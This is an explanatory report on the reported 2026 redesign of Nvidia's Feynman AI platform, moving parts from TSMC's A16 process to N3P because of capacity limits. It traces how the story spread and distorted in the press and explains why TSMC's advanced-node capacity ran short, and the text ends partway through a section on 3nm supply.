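# The reported redesign of Nvidia's Feynman AI platform because of TSMC capacity limits

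## What is Feynman, and why does Nvidia depend on TSMC to make it?

Feynman is the data-centre AI platform that Nvidia, the American chip designer, plans to release in 2028. On 22 March 2026 the Taiwanese business news site cnYES reported that Nvidia would change Feynman's design because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's main AI chips, could not offer enough capacity on A16, its most advanced production process. According to Malik's English account of the story, *Nvidia Hits A Snag* (2026), only the most critical parts of Feynman would stay on A16 and the rest would move to an older process, N3P. cnYES cited "industry reports" for this.

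### Who designs the chip and who makes it

Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories to make them. Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, calls this strategy "fabless", because chip factories are known as "fabs". Nvidia relies instead on foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, the foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, also supplies Nvidia's rival AMD. It made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report.

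Nvidia's engineers need a process design kit from TSMC before they can design a chip for it to make. The kit is a set of rules and electrical models describing what a particular production line can print. The engineers design the circuits within those rules and send the finished layout to TSMC, a step known as tape-out. TSMC turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates that shape the light falling on the silicon, and builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. It then cuts the wafer into dies, each a piece of silicon carrying a complete circuit. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield.

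Foundries measure capacity in wafers per month, so larger dies mean fewer chips from the same capacity. Nvidia's current Blackwell accelerators each contain two dies of slightly more than 800 mm², and fewer than 100 such dies fit on a wafer, according to heise online's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology*. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm² (π × 150²), enough for 88 dies of 800 mm² if no space were lost at the round edge. At two dies each, one wafer yields at most 44 accelerators, and fewer in practice because of edge losses and defective dies. The same wafer yields hundreds of phone processors of around 100 mm².

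The last stage is packaging. Large AI processors no longer fit on a single die, so designers divide them into chiplets, which are dies that work together in one package. TSMC joins them in two main ways. CoWoS places processor dies and stacks of fast memory side by side on a shared base, and SoIC stacks dies on top of one another. Nvidia thus depends on TSMC for advanced packaging as well as wafers. Chiplets also make the reported redesign conceivable, because the dies in one package can be made with different processes.

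### What a process is, and why Nvidia must choose one early

A process is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "3nm" and "2nm" once referred to a dimension on the chip, but they are now labels. N3P is an improved version of TSMC's 3nm technology and was in its second year of volume production in 2025. N2, the first member of the 2nm family, came next. It introduced a new kind of transistor, the nanosheet, and entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. N2P refines N2. A16, which TSMC also markets as 1.6nm, keeps the nanosheet transistor and supplies power from the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signals.

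According to TSMC, N2P runs 18% faster than N3E at the same power, or uses 36% less power at the same speed. TSMC's target is for A16 to run 8–10% faster than N2P or use 15–20% less power, and to fit up to 1.1 times as much circuitry into the same area. On these figures, most of the gain between N3P and A16 comes from moving to the 2nm family. The gain from N3P to N2P is a little smaller than the gain from N3E, because N3P is an improved version of N3E.

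A designer has to choose among these processes before laying out a chip, because every layout follows the design rules of one process, such as how narrow a wire may be and how close it may run to its neighbour. The rules largely carry over within a family. N2P uses the same rules as N2, and TSMC built A16 on the 2nm rules. They do not carry over between families, so engineers who have laid out a block of circuitry for A16 must lay it out again for N3P, which has a different transistor. Engineers also need to show that their circuits work in silicon before they commit a whole product to a new process. TSMC's annual report describes customers doing this on 2nm during 2025, qualifying reusable circuit blocks and sending in new tape-outs.

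Capacity also has to be planned years ahead. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 15 January, chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that TSMC now engages with customers at least two to three years ahead. He said a customer needs two or three years to design a complex product for a new technology, and another one to two years to bring it into full production. For Feynman to arrive in 2028, work would have had to begin between 2023 and 2025, and by March 2026 Nvidia would have been well into the design of its main dies. Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel, and TSMC, as the incumbent, benefits from stressing long lead times, but nothing in the public record of Nvidia's schedule contradicts his figures.

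Nvidia's customers plan just as far ahead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the company shows its roadmap two or three years early because data-centre owners must arrange land, power and capital. Nvidia therefore publicly promises products before the factories that will make them have started production. Stratechery interviewed Huang just after the March 2026 keynote, less than a week before the cnYES story. In *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said that Nvidia had planned its supply well with a couple of hundred partners and could support the demand it could see. But he did not think the supply of chips, or of anything else, was twice what Nvidia needed.

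### Nvidia's roadmap from Blackwell to Feynman

Nvidia has usually stayed a step behind TSMC's newest process. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be Among the First to Adopt TSMC A16* (2025) places the Hopper and Blackwell generations on 4nm and Rubin on 3nm, which TSMC had been running in volume since 2022. The trade press has had to guess the processes for future generations. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Reportedly The First & Only Customer For TSMC's Bleeding-Edge A16 Process* includes a table of Nvidia's processors with question marks beside the processes for Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman.

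| Generation | Nvidia's date | Process, according to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Launched in 2024 | 4nm |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3nm (N3P) |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Unconfirmed; Mujtaba suggests N2P |
| Feynman | 2028 | Unconfirmed; A16 in supply-chain reports |

Rubin's date is firmer than most on the roadmap. In the *Business* chapter of its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia puts the first production shipments in the second half of fiscal 2027, roughly August 2026 to January 2027.

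Nvidia first announced Feynman at GTC, its developer conference, in March 2025. After discussing Rubin and Rubin Ultra, Huang said only that the next generation would be named after the physicist Richard Feynman (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025). The roadmap, which Chen and Chen's *GTC 2025* (2025) described as running from 2026 to 2028, added that Feynman would have "next-gen" high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor) and would use Vera, the general-purpose processor, or CPU, that Nvidia had designed for Rubin.

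A year later, at GTC on 16 March 2026, Huang presented a fuller plan, part of which had changed. It included a new graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the AI computation; a new CPU called Rosa in place of Vera; the LP40, a companion chip for running trained models quickly; and new networking chips, with both copper and optical links between processors. The name Feynman covers all of these, although press reports often use it for the GPU alone. In *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*, Mujtaba (2026) called some of the differences from 2025 "big changes". In July 2026 Nvidia added that Rosa would use a new Nvidia-designed core, Rigel, as Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rosa CPU To Feature Rigel "Arm v9.2" Cores*.

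Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's 2026 roadmap also includes plans to use custom HBM and to stack the GPU's dies, which lie side by side in Rubin. Stacking shortens the paths that signals travel but traps heat in the lower dies. Chipmakers have yet to solve that problem for mass production, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026). Most stacks on the market so far pair a processor with cache memory, which gives off little heat, whereas a Feynman accelerator could draw more than 2,000 watts.

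In ordinary HBM, the memory manufacturer makes the control circuits, in a die at the bottom of the memory stack. Custom HBM lets Nvidia design those circuits itself and move them into its own processor, where a foundry such as TSMC would make them. If Nvidia does this, Feynman will need TSMC for work that memory companies used to do.

Huang did not name a process for Feynman at either conference. Some accounts of the 2026 keynote suggest that he did, including Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (2026), which lists fabrication on A16 among the innovations he introduced. In the transcript that Nvidia (2026) published, Huang discusses Feynman's processors and the links between them, but not how or where the GPU will be made. He did name manufacturers elsewhere in the speech, thanking Samsung for producing the LP30, an earlier relative of the LP40, and crediting TSMC with joint work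 on optical components. The A16 detail probably came from press reports from six months earlier.

### The 2025 reports that tied Feynman to A16

Those were supply-chain reports, which rely on unnamed people at suppliers, customers or investment firms. In mid-September 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times wrote that Nvidia was considering A16 for Feynman and might be among the first to adopt it, partly in response to AMD's plan to release 2nm data-centre chips in 2026. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed the story in English.

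By late October, the South Korean outlet EBN News was reporting that Nvidia was TSMC's only A16 customer so far, that the two companies were testing the process together, and that Apple had not begun talks about it, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Be TSMC's Only A16 Customer So Far* (2025). EBN News expected Nvidia to start ramping up A16 production in the second half of 2027, leaving about a year to improve yield before launch. The next day, TechNode published much the same account from the Chinese site IThome. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper that Mujtaba cites, also reported that Nvidia was the sole customer, and said that a TSMC plant in Kaohsiung, known as P3, would begin mass production in 2027 to suit Nvidia's roadmap.

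The arrangement is less well confirmed than the number of articles suggests, because most of them retell a few original stories whose anonymous sources may overlap. None of them quotes Nvidia or TSMC confirming it. "Only customer so far" describes the situation at one point in 2025, and other companies could have signed up since.

The claim is still technically plausible. Apple normally takes TSMC's newest process first, but phone processors can do without power delivery from the back of the chip, which adds cost and complexity. heise online expected Apple to go straight from N2 to A14, the process due in 2028. A16 is a better match for large AI processors. On the January 2026 call, TSMC recommended it for high-performance products with complex signal routes and dense power delivery. That description fits Nvidia's GPUs well, though Wei named no customer.

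The main argument against using A16 was cost. EBN News said Nvidia's restraint in choosing manufacturing processes had helped it reach an operating margin of 61% in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, and expected A16 to raise manufacturing costs sharply in 2027 and 2028. Commercial Times put the price of a wafer with back-side power at more than $30,000, against nearly $27,000 for Apple's 2nm wafers. These prices are rumours, because foundries do not publish theirs. Even if they are right, they would hardly have deterred Nvidia, which according to heise online can charge enough for AI chips to keep its gross margin above 70%.

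Reports that Feynman would use A16 continued into 2026 but remained unconfirmed. On 25 February, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GTC 2026 in Focus* (2026) cited the Korean outlet Chosun Biz in saying that Feynman would "reportedly" use the process. The article also repeated speculation that Nvidia might have Intel make some of the simpler parts, such as the input/output die, while TSMC kept the GPU core. The idea of splitting Feynman into more and less demanding dies made on different processes was therefore public about a month before cnYES reported that a shortage of A16 capacity had forced Nvidia to adopt it.

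## What did the March 2026 reports say, and where did they come from?

The Taiwanese outlet cnYES reported on Sunday 22 March that Nvidia would move parts of Feynman from A16 to N3P. The next day the Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese business newspaper, reported that a shortage of 2nm capacity might force Nvidia to rework the platform. Most English-speaking readers read these stories second- or third-hand, on websites that rewrote each other's summaries. These websites differed on how certain the redesign was, and several mentioned a fall in Nvidia's share price, although it happened before either story appeared.

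### The two Taiwanese stories

Malik's account of the cnYES story went up on Stocktwits, a social network for investors, at 1:42 a.m. New York time on Monday. Malik wrote that Nvidia was "planning to tweak the design" and that Nvidia and TSMC had together settled on the split between A16 and N3P, but did not specify which parts counted as critical. cnYES attributed its story only to "industry reports", which could mean stories in other media or talk among suppliers.

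The Economic Daily News story reached English readers through the financial site Investing.com, whose summary TradingPedia reworked. This version is more tentative, saying that Nvidia "may be forced to rework" Feynman because demand from AI companies such as Nvidia and Meta has filled TSMC's 2nm capacity through 2028 and possibly beyond. The newspaper also expected TSMC to raise prices. The summary doesn't mention N3P or dividing Feynman between two processes, and it gives no source for the newspaper's claims.

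A third item from the same Monday, GMT8 Press' *TSMC's 2-nanometer process capacity is in serious shortage* (2026), is a one-paragraph news flash in rough English, apparently a translation. It names no source, but most of it matches the Economic Daily News story. It adds that the shortage extends to A16, that even Nvidia, which it calls TSMC's largest customer, does not have enough capacity, and that prices will rise for four years.

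| Claim | Where it appeared | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia could not get enough A16 capacity | cnYES, according to Malik; also GMT8 Press | "Industry reports" (cnYES); none (GMT8 Press) |
| Only the most critical parts stay on A16 and the rest move to N3P | cnYES, according to Malik | "Industry reports" |
| TSMC's 2nm capacity is full through 2028, perhaps longer | Economic Daily News, according to TradingPedia; also GMT8 Press | None passed on in English |
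| Meta wants the same capacity | Economic Daily News, according to TradingPedia; also GMT8 Press | None passed on in English |
| TSMC will raise prices | Economic Daily News, according to TradingPedia; GMT8 Press adds "for the next four years" | None passed on in English |

The cnYES and Economic Daily News reports may not be independent. New York is 12 hours behind Taipei in March, so Sunday in New York lasts until noon on Monday in Taiwan. If Malik dated the cnYES story by American time, cnYES could have published it on Monday morning, after that day's Economic Daily News came out, and "industry reports" could then refer to the newspaper. cnYES could also have got the story a day early from its own contacts. A common origin seems more likely than two separate investigations because the reports overlap so closely in timing and content, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence.

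The most specific claim, the division between A16 and N3P, has the least support. Among the accounts dated 23 March, only Malik's includes it. The claim that TSMC's 2nm capacity was full has more support, since it had already been reported. Early in 2026 TrendForce relayed reports that orders from large technology companies had filled it. The Economic Daily News had just quoted Huang, after a dinner with suppliers, as saying that TSMC would have to work at full stretch that year. Commercial Times named AMD, Google and Amazon's cloud business as companies preparing to use 2nm, with Google and Amazon due to start in the second half of 2027. The March stories added the claim that the shortage was affecting a particular Nvidia product.

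The two stories also describe the shortage differently. The Economic Daily News reported a shortage of 2nm capacity, while cnYES reported a shortage of A16, the one member of the 2nm family for which Nvidia was reportedly the only customer. If Nvidia was still the only customer in March, other companies weren't competing with it for A16 wafers. Either their orders were filling factory space or equipment that A16 shares with the rest of the family, or TSMC wasn't building A16 capacity fast enough. Malik repeats the "first and only customer" claim two sentences before mentioning the shortage but doesn't reconcile the two. Shortly before GTC 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Offer First Look at Feynman at GTC 2026* had relayed a report that TSMC was expanding A16 capacity to meet Nvidia's demand. That report and the cnYES story could both be true, because the expansion could still have fallen short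 of what Nvidia wanted, but press accounts of A16 supply changed quickly.

None of these accounts includes a comment from Nvidia or TSMC, or any sign that a reporter asked for one. Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied the story at the time. Their silence is weak evidence either way. Nvidia had never said publicly that Feynman would use A16, so it could not have discussed moving parts of the platform to another process without revealing its original choice.

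### How the story hardened as it spread

Of the earliest reports, cnYES described the redesign as a plan and the Economic Daily News described it as a possibility. Most of the English rewrites also called it a possibility. Deep News' *NVIDIA May Need to Redesign Feynman AI Chip Platform*, dated 23 March, attributes the story only to "media reports" and says Nvidia "could be forced to redesign" the platform. AllMind AI's *Nvidia may redesign Feynman AI platform due to TSMC capacity shortage*, an automated summary for investors, has "may" and "report" in its headline.

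Other sites kept "may" in the first lines but then wrote as if Nvidia had already begun considering a redesign. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reposted *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Falls 3% as TSMC Capacity Crunch Threatens Feynman Chip* (2026) on its news page from the website CoinCentral. A few paragraphs in, the article says the shortage is "pushing NVIDIA to look at potential redesigns". *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock Drops 3% Amid TSMC Manufacturing Bottleneck Concerns* (2026), which MEXC reposted from another site, Blockonomi, says the shortage is "forcing Nvidia to evaluate alternative design approaches". Both articles credit the Economic Daily News, but Investing.com's summary of that newspaper's story doesn't describe engineers already considering alternatives.

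The Technology Express' *Nvidia To Redesign Feynman AI Chip Due To TSMC Capacity Shortage* drops the attribution altogether. It opens by stating that Nvidia "is reworking the design" and mentions neither Taiwanese outlet. Its details, with critical components on A16 and less essential ones on N3P, match the cnYES story. The reported plan probably came from cnYES, directly or through another site, but the article omits that cnYES relied on unnamed sources.

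The reported change also grew larger in the retelling. Malik used the word "tweak", while Circlo, another site that rewrote the story, said the shortage might require "a complete rethinking" of Feynman's architecture. Some accounts also added a possible delay. Deep News wrote that a design change could affect the release date, which is a reasonable inference. Rallies' *TSMC's Capacity Sold Out by Musk's $20B Terafab Plan*, an automated summary, says Feynman "may be redesigned or delayed", and The Technology Express says deliveries to customers may extend into 2029 or even 2030. Neither gives a source for a delay, and the accounts closest to the Taiwanese stories keep the 2028 date.

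The claim about price rises also became firmer as it was repeated. TradingPedia wrote that TSMC "is also expected to raise prices". CoinCentral wrote that TSMC had "signaled" annual increases through 2029, Blockonomi that it had "communicated plans" for them, and Circlo that the queue was prompting TSMC "to announce" them. None of the articles cites an announcement. The dates are consistent, since four years counted from 2026 end in 2029.

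Three of these articles, from CoinCentral, Blockonomi and Circlo, give nearly the same facts in nearly the same order, including an average analyst price target of $274.03 for Nvidia's shares. They are almost certainly rewordings of one text, so their agreement adds no evidence for a redesign.

### Errors in the retellings

Huang announced Feynman at GTC 2025, as Malik, TradingPedia and Deep News report, but CoinCentral, Blockonomi, Circlo and The Technology Express say Nvidia first presented it at GTC 2026. The Technology Express also puts the 2026 presentation on 15 March, a day before the keynote. The mistake about the year may come from pre-conference articles that promised a "first look" at Feynman at GTC 2026. It makes Nvidia seem to have been rethinking Feynman within a week of introducing it.

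According to the CoinCentral article on MEXC, Nvidia had secured A16 capacity for Rubin Ultra and for the GPUs that follow Vera Rubin, but the shortage was most acute at the Feynman stage. Feynman is the generation that follows Vera Rubin, so the article claims that Nvidia both has A16 capacity for Feynman and lacks it. The earlier reports also don't support the claim about Rubin Ultra. They connected A16 with Feynman, and heise online expected Rubin Ultra to come out first. Nvidia has not confirmed Rubin Ultra's process, so A16 can't be ruled out, but the claim seems to have no source.

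The Technology Express also wrote that Nvidia had originally designed Feynman "to rely fully on" A16. The 2025 reports did not go that far, since none of them accounted for every die in the package. The Technology Express also presents Intel making the input/output die as a way Nvidia might respond to the shortage, although that speculation predates the cnYES story. Calling the change a "redesign" assumes an earlier design with more of Feynman on A16, and no company statement describes one.

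Some reports also confused who was doing what. The GMT8 Press flash says that TSMC, rather than Nvidia, "plans to change the design" of Feynman, probably because the translation lost the subject of a sentence. The headline of the Rallies summary attributes the sell-out to Elon Musk's planned Terafab chip project, but the text cites the bank Mizuho as saying that TSMC was already full and unable to take more orders.

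Accounts of the competition for capacity were also imprecise. CoinCentral described Meta as a rival that was "ordering custom AI chips and GPUs". Only the custom chips clearly compete with Nvidia for wafers, because any GPUs that Meta buys from Nvidia are part of Nvidia's own demand. In *Nvidia's biggest hurdle is TSMC's capacity*, Ali, a retail investor, wrote that Meta, Apple, AMD, Google and Amazon were all filling the production line intended for Feynman. That list fits the 2nm family as a whole, but for A16 it conflicts with the reports that Nvidia was the only customer.

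### Did Nvidia's shares fall because of the report?

CoinCentral reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3.28% "on the news" on Monday 23 March, and Blockonomi reported that they closed down by the same amount that day. Both are wrong about the day. The shares fell 3.28% on Friday 20 March, from Thursday's close of $178.56 to $172.70, according to the daily prices in TensorWave Stock Dashboard's *NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) gives the same figure for Friday's close. On Monday, the first trading day after the cnYES story, the shares rose 1.70% to $175.64.

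The mistake probably came from a share-price page that still displayed Friday's change. CoinCentral put the $274.03 price target about 58.7% above the current price, which implies a current price of roughly $172.70, Friday's close. MEXC stamped the two articles 17:33 and 17:48 on 23 March without giving a time zone. If the stamps are in Taiwanese time, the New York market had not yet opened. If they are in Universal Time, it had more than two hours of trading left, so nobody could have known the closing price. If they are in New York time, the session was over, but Nvidia had finished it higher. The 2.82% fall that both articles give for TSMC may well be a Friday figure too.

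Friday's fall had other likely causes. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributed that day's losses across the market to rising oil prices, higher bond yields and the war between the United States and Iran. The S&P 500 index lost 1.5% and its technology sector 2.2%. Nvidia fell further than the sector, possibly because of news about Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Super Micro's shares dropped by a third after CNBC reported that prosecutors had charged several employees with smuggling chips into China. Malik mentions the same case, and links Nvidia's 6% loss over the four sessions before the cnYES story mainly to the tension between the United States and Iran. J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026) gives a close of $183.22 on 16 March, so the fall to $172.70 was 5.7%, which is close to Malik's figure.

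Monday's rise had little to do with Nvidia either. President Trump announced he was postponing strikes on Iranian power plants, oil fell by more than 10%, and the three main American share indexes each gained more than 1% (Reuters, *Wall Street indexes rally after Trump postpones strikes on Iran's power plants*, The Star, 2026). Roshan's midday article, *Nvidia stock rebounds around 3%* (2026), attributed Nvidia's gain to the Iran news. It discussed a new AI chip from Huawei among the risks to the company, but not Feynman.

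A small effect is still possible, because it could be hard to see in a rising market. Nvidia rose slightly more on Monday than the Nasdaq 100, which gained 1.22%, but less than several other chip companies, including ASML, Broadcom and Arm, which each gained more than 3%, according to Barchart's *Stocks Sharply Higher as President Trump Seeks to End Iran War* (2026). One day's prices are not enough to distinguish a reaction to the cnYES story from ordinary differences between chip shares, and Barchart's long list of the day's company news does not include Feynman. Nvidia's next large fall, 4.16% on Thursday 26 March, came several days after the story.

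## Why was TSMC short of capacity for its newest chips?

TSMC has confirmed that it was short of capacity, though neither it nor Nvidia has confirmed the reported Feynman redesign. "Still our supply is very tight," Wei told analysts on 16 April 2026 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Designers of AI chips were moving to 3nm and 2nm while phone makers still needed both. To serve them all in 2026, TSMC would have had to start building more factories in about 2023 and 2024, when its spending was flat.

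### Who wanted 2nm, and when

Phone makers are still the first to use 2nm. Early in 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* relayed Taiwanese press reports that Apple and Qualcomm are the main customers this year, and repeated a claim that Apple had secured more than half of the initial capacity. AI companies are following the phone makers to 2nm unusually soon.

| Company | Chips | Reported start on the 2nm family |
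|---|---|---|
| Apple | Processors, beginning with one for a MacBook | First customer |
| Qualcomm | Phone processors | 2026 |
| AMD | CPUs, then AI accelerators | 2026, then 2027 |
| Google | TPU accelerators | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium 4 accelerator | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | AI chips | No date reported |
| Nvidia | Feynman GPU, possibly the Rosa CPU | 2028, on A16 |

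Most of these dates come from unnamed industry sources, and some conflict. Commercial Times expected Google's eighth-generation TPU to use 2nm, whereas Chiam, Xie and Wang of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to stay on 3nm (*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). The Rosa entry rests on market talk that TechNews reported in July (*台積電 2 奈米再添 AI 大客戶*, 2026). If the talk is right, Nvidia will need 2nm wafers, and perhaps A16 wafers, for its CPU as well as its GPU.

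TSMC's accounts show that AI orders grew quickly while phone makers kept buying nearly as much as before. Revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI and server chips, rose from about $18.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, increasing its share of total revenue from 55% to 68%. Smartphone revenue fell only from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion, though its share dropped from 32% to 21%.

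AI chips also use far more silicon each than phone processors. Because they sell for so much more, their designers are less likely to object to TSMC's rising prices, according to *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, a late February 2026 article in the newsletter Culpium. Culpium calculated from TSMC's published data that Nvidia overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025, spending $23.3 billion to Apple's $20.7 billion.

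AI agents became a further source of demand during 2026. They carry out tasks in many steps and require more computing from ordinary CPUs as well as from accelerators. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), on 16 July, Wei said that nearly all the companies designing these CPUs were TSMC customers and used the same advanced processes as the designers of accelerators. TSMC had to balance wafers between CPUs and accelerators.

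Some of this demand may be exaggerated. Wei said he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks how its customers' data centres are progressing, to make sure that chips won't end up in storage.

### Why TSMC could not quickly make more

Chipmaking machines need a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and vibration. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC had run out of cleanroom space, so it had to construct new buildings before it could install more machines. In March 2026, they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years.

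TSMC's second factory in Arizona shows how long it takes to add capacity. The building was finished by January 2026, and TSMC planned to install the equipment that year. It expected volume production no earlier than the second half of 2027, at least 18 months after construction ended. Wei said the whole cycle, from developing a process through building capacity to high-volume production, takes more than five years, and five to seven years for A14.

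TSMC therefore made the investment behind its 2026 output several years earlier. In January, it reported capital spending of $167 billion over the previous five years and $101 billion over the previous three, including $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. By subtraction, it spent an average of $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 and about $30 billion in 2023. Spending fell slightly in 2023 and stayed down in 2024, just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off the AI boom. Chiam and colleagues note that spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, and conclude that TSMC was caught "flat-footed".

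Each dollar TSMC spends also adds less capacity than it used to. According to TSMC, the equipment and buildings needed to make 1,000 wafers a month cost substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost even more for A14. Wei said in July that toolmakers had also raised their prices.

Location also limits 2nm capacity. TSMC puts its newest process on its land in Taiwan, near its research staff, because the engineers who developed the process have to work closely with the factory while output rises. All five factories starting 2nm production in 2026 are in Taiwan. TSMC is closing two old plants there that use smaller wafers, partly to free space for advanced chips.

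A new factory also starts with a lower yield than it will reach later. This affects large dies most, so small phone chips suit the first year of a process better than large AI accelerators do. In the simplest model, defects fall at random, and the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 82% of phone processors of 100 mm² would work, but only 20% of AI dies of 800 mm². If engineers halved the number of defects, the figures would rise to 90% and 45%, so the same wafers would give about a tenth more working phone processors but more than twice as many working AI dies. These numbers are only an illustration, because TSMC does not publish its defect rates and designers of large chips add spare circuits so that they can sell many dies with a defect.

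TSMC says yields on N2, its 2nm process, have been good since volume production began, but the early months are still expensive. TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 as 2nm shipments grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

### Why the queue persists while capacity nearly triples

A month after the Feynman stories, Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, gave figures for 2nm at a company symposium in Silicon Valley. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026) reports that two factories in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung were starting volume production that year. Hou expected first-year output to be 45% higher than 3nm's in 2023. He also expected capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would make it about 2.9 times as large in 2028 as in 2026.

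Whether that ends the shortage depends on how far demand exceeds supply at the start and how fast demand grows. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said investors assumed demand for 3nm and newer processes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big".

If demand exceeds capacity by 40% in 2026, customers want 140 wafers for every 100 that TSMC can make. With capacity growing by 70% a year, TSMC can make 289 by 2028, which is enough only if demand grows by no more than 44% a year. If demand also grows by 70% a year, it reaches 405 wafers, and the shortfall increases from 40 wafers to 116 even though TSMC has nearly tripled its output.

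Demand may well be growing faster than 44%. In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, and in July Wei said the outlook had become stronger. Revenue also rises with prices, so it is an imperfect measure of demand for wafers. But demand for 2nm should grow faster than demand for AI chips overall, because designers are moving products to it from older processes.

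TSMC has raised its plans since April. Asked in July whether the 70% figure still held, Wei replied, "now is bigger". In October, Wei said annual capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Part of this may be growth moved forward from 2028, because a doubling in 2027 followed by 45% growth in 2028 gives about the same total as two years at 70%. Wei's July answer suggests the total has also risen.

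Even so, Wei told analysts in October that the gap between demand and capacity was still large. He said TSMC could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

### How far ahead customers have to book

Customers tell TSMC how many wafers they will need each quarter. TSMC tells them how many they will get, and they then pay to secure their place. Culpium reported that payment was due about six months before manufacturing began. Making and packaging the chips took another four to six months, so a designer had to commit up to a year before delivery. Customers who need wafers sooner can ask for a "hot lot", a rush order at a much higher price, but TSMC doesn't guarantee that it will accept one.

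The wait for N2 was longer. In February 2026, according to Culpium's unnamed sources, TSMC was urging customers to apply for capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027, and the lead time might soon reach six quarters. Large blocks of capacity were nearly sold out for the next two years, though smaller bookings were still possible. The largest customers were already booking two to three years ahead.

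That covers much of the period when TSMC would have to start making Feynman dies for a 2028 launch. As TSMC's largest customer, Nvidia was well placed to book early, but what it had booked is unknown. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors in February that Nvidia had inventory and supply commitments for future demand, including shipments "extending into calendar 2027". In the remarks Culpium quoted, Kress did not mention 2028.

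### How A16 could run short with only one customer

The 2025 reports named Nvidia as the only customer for A16, so a shortage of A16 is surprising. The most likely explanation is that A16 and N2 wafers need many of the same machines. Nvidia could then be the only company ordering chips powered from the back and still compete with Apple, AMD and others for the equipment that makes the transistors on the front.

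TSMC counts A16 as part of its 2nm family. Hou's growth figures are for 2nm as a whole, and TSMC has not published a separate figure for A16.

A16 keeps N2P's gate density and its options for mixing different kinds of circuit cell, according to the DigiTimes account relayed by 李 in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*. TSMC also made as few changes as possible to the front of the chip, according to 황 (2026) in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, which draws on the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. Most of the steps that build the transistors should therefore be similar for both processes. The factory then has to thin the A16 wafer from behind, make contacts that reach each transistor from the back, and add the power wiring. N2 wafers don't need these steps, so TSMC has to buy equipment that only A16 uses.

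Some evidence suggests that N2 and A16 will also share factory sites. Culpium reports that TSMC's third Arizona factory will make both kinds of wafer. DigiTimes linked Nvidia's A16 production to P3, a plant in Kaohsiung, where three factories are starting 2nm production in 2026. These reports don't show how many machines the two processes share, and TSMC has not said whether it can switch a line freely from one to the other.

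Competition for shared machines fits the Economic Daily News report that capacity was full across the whole 2nm family. A shortage of equipment for processing the back of the wafer would better explain why cnYES singled out A16. TSMC would have had reason to be cautious about buying that equipment, since it would sit idle if A16's only reported customer ordered less than expected. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell which mattered more without a capacity figure for A16.

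### The shortage of 3nm, the reported fallback

Using N3P, a 3nm process, would not obviously have solved Nvidia's capacity problem in March 2026. Ten days before the cnYES story, Chiam and colleagues described 3nm capacity as one of the biggest constraints on AI, perhaps the biggest.

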